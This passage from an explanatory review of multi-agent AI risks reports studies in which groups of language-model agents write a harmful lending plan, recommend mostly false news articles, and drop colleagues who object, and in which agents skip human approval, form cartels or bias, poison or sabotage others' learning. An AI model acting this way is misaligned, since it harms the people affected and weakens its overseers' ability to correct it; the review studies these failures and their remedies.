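With the newer model, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and most of the business advantage disappeared too. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false articles both alone and in a group, so the gap stayed the same. A better model can close the gap, but an operator can't tell from the model's behaviour alone whether it will.

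Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini, had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, so a group had less room to do worse. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly, and their organisations did worse at business than single agents. All five models are from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models.

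### Why the organisations did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and identified the division of work as one cause. A single agent saw the whole request and explicitly considered its ethics. In an organisation, an agent assigned to project revenue or search the web did only that, and constraints that a manager left out of its instructions tended to get lost. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but others ignored their emails and sometimes stopped writing to them.

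The agents' helpfulness also contributed to harm. When one agent proposed something unethical, others often added a warning or a compliance plan instead of rejecting it, though the same model would often have refused if it were working alone. The lending proposal, for example, contained both the harmful targeting and a plan for documenting that it was justified.

In a news project, the agents may simply have misunderstood each other. One agent wrote in the documentation that the program should limit false information. Another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. In that run, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20 per cent in a run with a single agent. The mistake resembles the failures in shared codebases, where each agent's work passed its own tests but the pieces didn't work together.

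Review didn't prevent these failures. Agents in the software teams had to get a colleague's approval for their work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to favour false articles. These teams weren't compared with teams that had no reviewers, so review may still have helped a little.

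These explanations come from reading transcripts, not from experiments that removed one cause at a time. Shen and colleagues did vary the structure of the consultancy, using 90 randomly chosen organisations of 3 to 16 agents. Whether the agents formed a hierarchy or all had equal rank made little difference. Their instructions mattered more, and ethics scores fell as more agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

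Spera's theorem doesn't cover this experiment because the organisation gained no new capability. A single Opus 4.1 agent already had everything it needed to write the harmful lending plan, but working in an organisation removed a reason not to write it. An audit of what the agents could do would have found no difference between the single agent and the group.

### Agents that would each ask permission

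An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In the off-switch game, a standard model of corrigibility, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. If the agent is unsure whether the action is good and the person knows, the agent has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a harmful action.

However, people make mistakes. In Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, the person approves an action of value *u* with probability

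$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, an action worth 1 point gets approval about 73 per cent of the time. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent is willing to wait exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent asks when it is very unsure of the result, but acts without asking when it is confident of a good one, because the person might wrongly refuse. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, it asks when its average estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5.

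Now suppose two agents, A and B, each control an advertising campaign for the same firm and can launch it, ask the manager or scrap it. If only one campaign runs, each agent expects a profit of 0.48 points from its own and a loss of 0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If both run, they share one budget, and the firm earns 40 per cent of A's result plus 60 per cent of B's. The table shows each agent's estimate of the firm's expected profit, with A's first.

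| | B launches | B asks | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers to ask, since 0.49 is more than 0.48, so each is corrigible on its own. But if B asks, A does slightly better by launching, and once A launches, B does better by launching too. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, although both would expect a higher profit if both asked.

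If B launches, A's launch changes the firm's profit by $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2$, or $0.4(u_1 - u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the results of the two campaigns when run alone. A expects this change to be 0.384 points, with a variance of 0.32 if the two results are independent. It would ask only if the expected change were at most half the variance, or 0.16, so it does not ask. Uncertainty is what makes asking worthwhile, and sharing the budget has reduced A's uncertainty much more than its expected gain. A also sees a risk that the manager would run only B's campaign if asked.

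Both agents want the firm to make money and would receive the same actual profit, so their interests don't conflict. They disagree about which campaign is better, and they expect the manager to make mistakes. If the manager never made mistakes, asking would always be at least as good as acting, because the manager would pick the best of the remaining options.

Agrawal and colleagues also proved that corrigibility carries over to the group if the values of the agents' actions simply add up. The change in profit from A's launch is then $u_1$ whatever B does, so A makes the same choice as it would alone. If the two agents in the example had separate budgets and their campaigns didn't affect each other's results, both would ask. But even a small interaction between the campaigns can change this. If running both brings a bonus of 0.15 points, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign alone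 expects to add 0.55. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent launches instead of asking.

When agents serve different principals, the problem can arise even if the people in charge make no mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for approval, each country gets 6 points, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, much as in the joint-task game. A system that estimates less than a one-in-three chance that the other will wait does better by acting, although it would have waited if the other system were off.

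These results were calculated from a model rather than observed in real agents. The agents in the model choose at the same moment, can't talk to each other and don't change their beliefs. Language-model agents may not weigh expected profits this way. Communication could help two agents agree to wait, but it could also let one mislead the other.

A different remedy is to stop agents from trading off obedience against profit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety goals such as obedience strict priority over the task reward, so no expected gain from the task can outweigh them. An advertising agent built this way would ask even when it expected to lose money by asking. The paper extends its guarantee to agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of a violation when agents have learned their goals imperfectly. An operator could build all its own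 agents this way, but it couldn't require the same of another country's cyber defences.

### Contracts between agents

Engineers have long built reliable systems from parts that different people designed. One method is the assume-guarantee contract, which states what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

In the hospital, agent A could guarantee to release only statistics about groups of ten or more patients, but that alone doesn't protect everyone. If A reveals how many people in a group of eleven have diabetes, and then how many in the same group without Mr Smith, the difference reveals whether Mr Smith has it. A's contract must therefore also include the assumption that no one requests statistics about two groups that differ by only a few people. The agents that send requests to A must guarantee this.

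The hospital then has three things to check:

- Each agent keeps its guarantee as long as its assumptions hold.
- The other agents' guarantees cover those assumptions.
- All the guarantees together rule out the forbidden result.

Each agent's maker can do the first check separately. The other checks cover the whole group, but they require only the agents' contracts, not their code. Contracts don't contradict Spera's theorem because the theorem applies to checks that don't cover the combination of agents.

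Contracts between agents may be circular. If A promises to behave only if B does, and B promises to behave only if A does, both could misbehave without breaking their promises. The usual solution requires each agent to keep its guarantee at every step as long as the other kept its own through the previous step. Neither agent can then misbehave first without breaking its promise.

The main limitation is that somebody has to know that overlapping groups reveal individuals before they can write a contract against it. Spera notes that the method checks a fixed group against a property chosen in advance, whereas a closure lists everything that a growing group could reach. But a closure too is limited to the rules that somebody has written down. If the hospital doesn't know that birth dates and postcodes can identify people, both methods will pass the dangerous group.

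Contracts can also exclude useful work. A researcher studying a rare disease may need statistics about six patients, which A's contract doesn't allow.

A further problem is that language-model agents don't reliably keep their guarantees. If each of 20 agents keeps its guarantee in 99 per cent of tasks, and their failures are independent, all 20 keep their guarantees in only 82 per cent of tasks. Enforcing the contract with ordinary software is therefore safer. For example, a database can refuse to answer questions about small groups without relying on the agent's judgement. It is much harder for software to make an agent take a colleague's ethical objection seriously, although software could hold back a proposal until someone has answered every objection.

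Formal checks can also examine a combination directly. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) found 20 violations that appeared only when models of the protocols agents use to communicate were combined. But checking a small model can miss faults in the real system or report faults that the real system doesn't have.

### Testing the assembled system

The most direct way to find failures that nobody predicted is to run the whole group and see what it does. Shen and colleagues' experiment did this and found that agents dropped a colleague from their emails for raising objections, without anyone having to predict it. The single-agent baseline is important because without it, a poor result could just reflect a poor model.

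An operator can't test every possible group. Twenty different agents could form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. The operator has to test the combinations it plans to use and retest when they change. The results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 suggest that it should also retest after replacing the model, even if every agent keeps its role. Such tests can be expensive. A single run of the benchmark by Paliskara and colleagues used billions of tokens.

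Even a test of the right group can miss rare failures. Shen and colleagues ran each software task 50 times. If a group completes 50 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Contracts and closure checks can cover every case their models describe, and tests can reveal what the models left out, so the two work best together.

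In August 2026, Anderson found almost no multi-agent evaluations in the system cards of new models, the reports in which developers describe their safety tests. The exceptions were some basic tests of group capabilities for Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, the simulated market in which Claude agents formed cartels.

A developer also can't test groups that other people will put together later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by who governs the agents. Where one organisation runs them all, it can test the whole system and change any part. Where several organisations share a platform, they must agree on common rules, and none of them can inspect or change everything alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so nobody can approve the group before it starts work.

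## Why each operator spends too little on protecting its agents

When nobody can approve a group in advance, its security depends on how much each operator chooses to spend on protecting its own agents. An operator can filter the messages its agents read, restrict their tools or pay people to check what they do. This spending has an externality, because a compromised agent can harm other agents that trust it.

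The standard model of this problem comes from air travel. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. As Kunreuther and Heal (2002) recount in *Interdependent Security*, the bomb entered the baggage system in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Kunreuther and Heal use the term interdependent security for situations where one party's risk depends on how well others protect themselves.

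### Two operators

Suppose operators A and B each run an agent, and the two agents exchange files. Protection costs *c*. An unprotected operator has a probability *p* of a direct breach, which costs *L*, and a probability *q* of passing a breach on to its partner. Protection stops direct breaches but not those that come from the partner, because the agent trusts the partner's files. A second breach adds no loss, because the data has already leaked. A's expected costs are as follows.

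| | B protects | B doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | $c$ | $c + qL$ |
| **A doesn't protect** | $pL$ | $pL + (1-p)\,qL$ |

The factor $1-p$ appears because a breach from B matters only if A hasn't already suffered one of its own.

If B protects, A should do so when $c < pL$. If B doesn't, A should protect when

$$c + qL < pL + (1-p)\,qL, \quad\text{or}\quad c < p(1-q)L.$$

This limit is lower because A's protection is wasted whenever a breach arrives through B anyway.

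With *L* = 100 and *p* = *q* = 0.2, protection is worth 20 points to A if B protects and 16 if B doesn't. The next table gives A's expected costs for two prices of protection.

| | B protects | B doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects, *c* = 18** | 18 | 38 |
| **A protects, *c* = 25** | 25 | 45 |
| **A doesn't protect** | 20 | 36 |

At a price of 18, it is an equilibrium for both operators to protect their agents and also for neither to, but each operator's costs are twice as high if neither does. As in the joint-task game, each operator's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A should protect only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

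If protection takes 25 points from an operator, A does better without it whatever B does. The same holds for B, so neither protects, and each loses 36 points instead of the 25 it would lose if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever protection takes between 20 and 36 points.

The price of anarchy is highest, at 2.25, when protection costs just over 16. It falls to 2 at a cost of 18 and to 1.44 at a cost of 25. The relative loss is therefore worst when protection is cheap enough that each operator would buy it if it trusted the other to do the same.

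A and B need to trust each other because we assumed that a second breach adds no loss. If every breach added another 100 points of loss, protection would save A 20 points whatever B did. At a price of 18, both would then protect without having to trust each other, but at 25 they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The original assumption fits a stolen customer list, since a second theft of the same list adds little harm, but it doesn't fit fraudulent payments, where each one adds to the loss.

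### Critical mass in larger groups

Protection can be worth much less in a larger group when a breach can spread from one member to all the others, as a computer virus can. A bomb, by contrast, can destroy only one plane. If an operator has *k* unprotected partners and each can independently pass on a breach, its own protection helps only if none of them does. Protection is then worth $p(1-q)^k L$.

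| Unprotected partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of protection | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 2.7 |

Kunreuther and Heal show that this value approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. In the airline version, where a dangerous bag goes to only one of the other airlines, the value stays above 16 points no matter how many airlines there are. An operator that lets only two outside agents send it files therefore has more reason to protect itself than one that accepts files from everybody.

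Suppose protection costs 10 points and there are ten operators. If none of them protects, each can expect to lose about 89 points, yet none has a reason to start. If five protect, protection is worth only 8.2 points to each of the others, because each still has four unprotected partners. But if six protect, it is worth 10.2 points to each of the remaining four, so they all protect too, an effect economists call tipping. The first six then have no reason to stop.

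In a later paper also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) characterise the smallest coalition that can tip a group in this way. They show that this coalition is also the cheapest, so a regulator with a limited budget should concentrate it on these operators instead of spreading it over everyone.

### Free riding

Protection by others can also have the opposite effect and weaken your reason to protect yourself. If a vaccine works perfectly and everyone else has had it, you gain nothing from it unless you could catch the disease from outside the group. Unlike protection in the airline case, the vaccine also protects you against infection by others.

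Suppose A's protection blocks breaches from B as well as direct ones. It now saves A 36 points if B is unprotected, but only 20 if B is protected. At a price of 25, exactly one of them buys protection and the other free rides. Their total cost is 45 points, compared with 50 if both bought it, so free riding doesn't always leave the pair worse off. At a price of 40, however, neither buys protection and the total is 72. If one did, it would be 4 points worse off, but its partner would be 16 points better off.

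Free riding is also a problem when operators share a defence. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, analyse a group whose risk depends only on its total spending. Suppose four operators use a common monitoring service, and each has an expected loss of 100/(1 + *X*) points if they spend *X* points in total. The operator that can run the service most cheaply pays for all of it and stops at 9 points, because spending another point would reduce its own expected loss by less than a point. Each operator then has an expected loss of 10, so the group's total cost, including the 9 points spent, is 49. Spending 19 points would minimise the total cost, at 39.

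Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, compare the two kinds of protection in large random networks. Strong protection blocks every breach. Weak protection blocks direct breaches but not those from neighbours. If nobody protects, the share *h* of agents that suffer a breach satisfies

$$h = 1 - (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda q h},$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of neighbours and *q* is now the chance that a breached agent infects a given neighbour. The exponential is the probability that no neighbour infects the agent. With ten neighbours on average, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.5, more than 99 per cent of agents suffer a breach.

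If weak protection costs 5 per cent of the loss from a breach, nobody in this network buys it. Even if all the others were protected, it would save an agent only 1 per cent of the loss. Yet if everyone bought it, no breach could start. The price of anarchy is $hL/c$, or about 20. If strong protection costs the same, some agents buy it and others free ride, and Lelarge and Bolot's formula gives a price of anarchy of about 1.07. At this price, free riding on strong protection does far less harm than the prisoner's dilemma that weak protection creates.

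Better protection can reduce the number of agents that buy it at a given price. Lelarge and Bolot explain that when protection is imperfect, many agents must buy it to keep the network safe, but when it improves, some can stop buying it and rely on the rest. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) gives an example in which early buyers make protection more attractive to others, while later buyers make it less attractive. Lelarge proves that in either case, a planner who minimised the group's costs would have more agents protect themselves than do so at equilibrium.

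Protection also depends on how agents are connected. In *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, La (2015) finds that only agents with at least a certain number of connections protect themselves. La also derives an upper limit on the price of anarchy, which some networks reach. This limit depends on the average number of connections and often grows more than proportionally with it.

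As the average number of connections per agent grows, more agents tend to protect themselves, but a single infected agent becomes more likely to start a widespread cascade. La suspects that the extra protection leads some well-connected agents to free-ride on it, which gives an infection better routes through the network.

These results assume that operators judge their risks correctly. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) also derives bounds for defenders who misjudge the probability of an attack.

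### Operators of AI agents

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents. An operator pays the whole cost of its monitoring and audits, while most of the benefit goes to others. They add that a group may be only as secure as its weakest member, since one server with maliciously altered tool descriptions can compromise every agent that connects to it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a formal model for financial institutions that run AI agents. An institution's reach is 1 for itself, plus *t* for every institution that a breach can spread to directly, plus $t^2$ for every path of two steps, and so on. Here *t* measures how easily breaches spread. The amount of protection that institution *i* chooses and the amount that would be best for the group are

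$$x_i^{\text{own}} = \frac{w\lambda_0}{\kappa}\,M_{ii}, \qquad x_i^{\text{best}} = \frac{w\lambda_0}{\kappa}\,z_i,$$

where *w* is the loss from a breach, $\lambda_0$ the underlying breach rate and $\kappa$ a measure of how steeply the cost of protection rises. The institution's whole reach is $z_i$, and $M_{ii}$ is the part that stays with it or comes back to it.

Suppose a data vendor's agent supplies data to two banks' agents, *t* is 0.5, and breaches can't travel back to the vendor or between the banks. The vendor's reach is 2, but the vendor itself accounts for only 1 of that, so it buys half as much protection as would be best for the group. The banks can't infect anyone, so they buy the right amount. A supervisor that set the same standard for all three would ignore this difference. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend scaling requirements to an institution's position in the network,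 not just to its own risk.

They also argue that coordination can't solve the problem because each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do. This follows from their assumption that protection reduces expected losses by a fixed amount, as in the two-operator example, where every breach added a loss of 100 points. If one breach does nearly all the possible damage, trust between operators can still help. They conclude that only cutting connections or requiring a minimum level of protection would solve the problem, but in their model a subsidy equal to the benefit for others would also work.

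*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) looks at a firm that deploys AI agents and ignores the damage to outsiders. If a breach costs customers and partners three times as much as it costs the firm, the firm counts only a quarter of the total damage. *Delegation Rights* (2026) also includes costs to platforms and third parties, which fall as the agent's side invests more in reducing risk.

Competition between operators can raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms. These firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a safer model lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit of its investment. The paper covers everyday errors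 such as bad advice to customers, not breaches that spread between operators.

Researchers still apply interdependent security to AI agents by analogy. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and say the main open problem is fitting the model to real data. Their result gives a reason to expect operators to spend too little on protection, but not an estimate of the shortfall.

Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters car theft in general, and buyers receive less than a tenth of the total benefit. A visible burglar alarm instead shifts risk to the neighbors. If a thief would have picked one of ten houses at random but avoids the one with an alarm, the risk to each of the other nine rises from one in ten to one in nine. If attackers look for easy targets, operators could therefore spend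 too much on visible protection that only diverts attacks to other operators.

Low spending alone does not prove there is a problem. Lelarge shows that, in a broad class of cases where extra spending brings diminishing returns, an operator that cares only about its expected costs should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect without protection.

### Remedies

Which remedy works depends on whether the operators lack trust in each other or a private reason to protect their agents. In the two-operator example where protection doesn't stop breaches from a partner, the obstacle at a price of 18 is a lack of trust. At a price of 25, an operator does better without protection even if it trusts its partner completely.

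**Fines and subsidies** can solve both problems. At a price of 18, a fine of just over 2 points makes protection worthwhile even if the partner has none. The regulator could abolish the fine once both protect, because neither would then want to stop. At a price of 25, the fine must exceed 9 points to get protection started and stay above 5 to keep it going. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay it, whereas nobody pays the fine if everyone complies. Either way, the regulator must be able to tell who is protected.

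**Liability** makes each operator pay for the damage it passes on. An unprotected operator in the example then has an expected cost of at least 36 points, so it protects at either price. But proving where a breach came from is difficult. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the cost of such disputes is a reason to make each party bear its own losses unless there is clear negligence. Naghizadeh and Liu describe a less demanding rule, under which an operator pays a penalty after an incident only if it had spent less than a set amount on security.

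**Insurance** helps only if the insurer can offer a discount that covers the price of protection. If each operator has its own insurer and B is unprotected, protection reduces A's expected loss from 36 points to 20, so A's insurer can offer a discount of 16, which doesn't cover a price of 18. A single insurer for both operators saves 36 points per client if both protect, so it can offer each a discount that covers even a price of 25.

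The insurer also has to check that its clients are protected. Otherwise, insured operators have less reason to protect themselves, and insurance could destroy an equilibrium in which everyone does. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) cites research suggesting that the insurance market may fail because a breach that spreads can cause catastrophic losses for insurers. It also cites a finding that a security company with many clients takes into account how its clients affect each other, but that operators want to hire such a company only when the group is small.

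**Minimum standards** work at both prices if someone enforces them. Kunreuther and Heal suggest combining private inspections with insurance. But a uniform standard can require too much protection. If protection also blocks breaches from partners and costs 25 points, requiring both operators to protect their agents raises their total cost from 45 points to 50. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise investment in safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the model's supplier out of the market.

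Operators can also set standards themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have required every member to screen bags and let members refuse bags from airlines that didn't. Operators of AI agents could likewise refuse connections from unprotected agents. At a price of 18, a credible promise to protect one's agents is enough. At 25, an operator will keep its promise only if being excluded would cost it more than 5 points in lost business.

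Taxes can correct this underspending by charging operators for the effects of their choices on others. La shows that in large networks, under certain technical conditions, such taxes lead to a single equilibrium that is also the best outcome for the group. Whoever sets the taxes has to estimate how much each operator's spending affects everyone else.

Naghizadeh and Liu's scheme does not need a regulator who knows everything. Operators propose spending levels and prices to each other, and the rules make the best outcome for the group the only equilibrium. In the monitoring example, each operator would pay 4.75 points towards the service and have an expected loss of 5, for a total of 9.75. This is slightly below the previous total of 10 for each free rider and far below the 19 for the service's only funder.

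An operator can do even better by staying out. The other three would then spend about 16.3 points on the service, while the outsider would spend nothing and have an expected loss of only about 5.8. Naghizadeh and Liu note that participation might therefore have to be compulsory, for example as a condition of doing business with the government.

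## What one faulty or hostile agent does to a group of learners

If operators spend too little on protection, a large network will probably contain some compromised agents. Rules that work well among honest agents can then fail, even if only one agent in the group is compromised.

Suppose five agents estimate how many minutes a job will take, and the group uses the mean. Four honest agents report 4, 5, 5 and 6, and a faulty one reports 100. The mean is 24, although the honest agents' mean is 5. The fifth agent can set the mean to any value, since adding 5 to its report adds 1 to the mean. If the group instead drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the other three, it gets 5.33. The fifth agent can then move the result only between 4.67 and 5.33.

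### Agreement when some agents may lie

A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, through fault or malice, including telling different peers different things. The name comes from a story about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Without signed messages, a group can guarantee agreement among its honest members despite *f* Byzantine agents only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total.

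Three agents are too few to tolerate one liar. Suppose A tells B and C whether to start a job, and B and C then compare what they heard. B heard "start", but C reports that A said "wait". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. Since A may be honest, B must follow it and start. By the same reasoning, C must wait if it heard "wait" from A. So if A told them different things, B starts and C waits, and the two honest agents disagree.

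Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A told them, and each follows the majority of its three messages. If D lies, B and C each have two true messages and one false one. If A lies, the other three all have the same messages, so they reach the same decision.

Signatures would let agent B check what agent A really told agent C, so smaller groups could agree. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a signed message can still be false.

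If agents can't all talk directly, the network must also stay connected after the loss of any 2*f* agents (Anand and Pappas, 2026, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*). A ring of a hundred agents doesn't meet this condition even with only one lying agent, because removing two agents can split it. If messages from the two directions contradict each other, the receiver can't tell which is false.

Classical agreement methods give every honest agent a fixed rule, so any departure from it is a fault. But learning agents try random actions and learn from different experiences, so an unusual report may be honest. Tulane University's *Learning to Secure Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Systems* describes exploration and decentralisation as sources of weaknesses that neither single learners nor traditional distributed systems have.

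Language-model agents add another difficulty because they exchange free text, which a program can't sort from lowest to highest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes that an agent can't tell on its own which of its neighbours' messages to trust. Agreement is also a weaker goal than correctness, because honest agents can all agree on a wrong answer.

### Language models that have to agree on a number

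Language-model agents often fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without hostile agents succeeded within 50 rounds. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents, which use a small open-weight model, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, and groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8 per cent.

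Distrust also reduced success, even when every agent was honest. The larger model's success rate was 59.1 per cent when the instructions mentioned that some agents might be hostile, compared with 75.4 per cent without the warning.

Even one hostile agent among eight honest ones greatly reduced the success rate. The hostile agents mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely led it to stop with an invalid result. They had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't tell their peers conflicting things as A did in the three-agent example.

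Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming extreme proposals would help. Fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model had to agree on a number while hostile agents pushed towards the two ends of the range. In theory, the honest agents could have tolerated seven hostile ones. In one set of ten runs with two hostile agents, only one run succeeded. When software removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them, all ten runs succeeded.

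The filter works without an exact count of hostile agents. When it removed six proposals from each end of the range, all runs succeeded with zero, two or four hostile agents. Without the filter, only 60 per cent of runs succeeded even when no agents were hostile. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the models fewer and more similar proposals to consider, rather than from blocking hostile agents.

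These models are much weaker than current ones. The hostile agents also made extreme proposals, which are the kind the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a hostile agent could evade the filter by keeping its proposals within the range of the honest ones.

### How one agent can redirect the others' learning

When agents learn from each other's estimates, the damage from false reports can build up beyond a single bad decision. In consensus-based reinforcement learning, each agent sees only its own reward but tries to maximise the team's average. Each agent updates an estimate from its own reward, then averages the result with its neighbours' estimates. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves that if one agent shares its estimates but ignores everyone else's, the others' estimates converge to that agent's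 and the whole network learns to serve its objective.

Two agents are enough to see why. A earns 2 points a round and B earns 10, so the team average is 6, and if both agents share and average, both estimates approach 6. Now B ignores A and keeps its estimate at 10. In every round, A moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its own reward, then takes the midpoint between the result and B's 10. A's estimate settles at

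$$\frac{10 + 2\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is 9.27 for $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 9.92 for $\alpha$ = 0.01. Learners usually reduce $\alpha$ over time so that their estimates converge, but they don't reduce the weight they give to their neighbours. A's own experience therefore counts for less and less, and its estimate approaches 10.

The proof by Figura and colleagues covers a single bad agent in a network of any size, as long as the network is connected on average. It assumes that every agent sees the whole situation and uses linear estimates.

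The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Attacks on Learning in Multi-agent Systems* describes a related result for fictitious play, in which agents expect each other to choose actions as often as they did in the past. One agent can move such a game to an equilibrium it prefers by departing from the learning rule. The others can benefit too. In the joint-task game from the beginning, suppose both agents have done solo tasks for ten rounds. If B then turns up for the joint task 31 times in a row, A's estimate of the probability that B will turn up passes three quarters, and A joins too. B gives up 93 points over those 31 rounds, after which both agents gain 1 point a round.

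An agent can also bias another's learning without sending it any messages. Many learners find out how to lower their costs by changing their actions slightly at random and watching what happens. This works if the agents' experiments are independent, because the effects of the others' experiments then cancel out on average. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, analyse what happens when information about one agent's experiments leaks to a second agent, which correlates its own experiments with them. The first agent then attributes some of the second one's effect to itself. On average, it estimates the effect of its action $x_1$ on its cost $C_1$ as

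$$\frac{\partial C_1}{\partial x_1} + k\,\frac{\partial C_1}{\partial x_2},$$

where *k* measures the strength of the correlation. More data doesn't remove the second term.

Tang and colleagues proved that both agents end up close to a new resting point if *k* isn't too large. The proof covers two agents in games where learning would otherwise lead reliably to a single equilibrium, and it assumes the average correlation between the leaked signal and the experiments stays constant. The leak can be noisy and intermittent.

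In a simulation with two shared resources, the second agent received a noisy signal in three quarters of the rounds. The first agent's total use at the resting point fell from 2.67 units to 1.92, while the second agent's rose from 3.67 to 4.02. The deceiver's cost fell by 1.15, while the victim's rose by about 0.77 by the paper's cost formula. Their combined cost fell because the resources were congested and the two agents together used less of them. An operator watching only the group total would have seen an improvement.

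The remedy is to keep experiments private until they take effect. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, the agents returned to near the original equilibrium when the signal arrived one round late, or when the first agent drew a new experiment after the leak.

False rewards can do similar damage. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* that, for a similar class of games, an attacker can move the whole group to a different resting point by falsifying the rewards one agent observes. The total falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero, and an auditor who looked only at late rounds might find almost nothing wrong.

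The guaranteed shift can be small in large groups. In a standard market model, it shrinks in proportion to the number of sellers. Yao and colleagues also found that learning methods that converge faster tolerate less falsification. An operator that expects tampering may therefore want slower learning, even though fast learning brings honest agents close to a good outcome sooner.

### What a learner can't find out

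A bad agent can also behave well while the others learn and do harm later. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which some hidden members may take different actions from the ones planned for them. The learner sees the plan, the rewards and the resulting situations, but not what each member actually did. Its goal is to find a policy that does as well as possible against the worst the bad members could do.

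Sun and Wang proved that no algorithm can guarantee this in every environment. Suppose two robots carry a load every day and a learner picks the left or right route. The second robot is compromised, and the learner may know it. While this robot cooperates, both routes earn 1 point. If it starts sabotaging, the safe route still earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. The safe route is left in one possible environment and right in another.

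If the second robot cooperates for 1,000 days, the records are the same in both worlds. Each route is unsafe in one of them, so in at least one world the learner is exposed to sabotage on at least 500 days on average. It still earns all 1,000 points, so it can't detect the danger from its rewards.

The learner can do better if the bad agents reveal how much harm they can do. Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose shortfall against worst-case behaviour is limited by two terms. The first grows with roughly the square root of the number of rounds, and the second is the difference between the harm the bad agents did and the harm they could have done. The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. Even for two agents with two actions each and one decision per round, the first term exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first five million rounds. The algorithm also has to solve a hard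 optimisation problem in every round, for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method.

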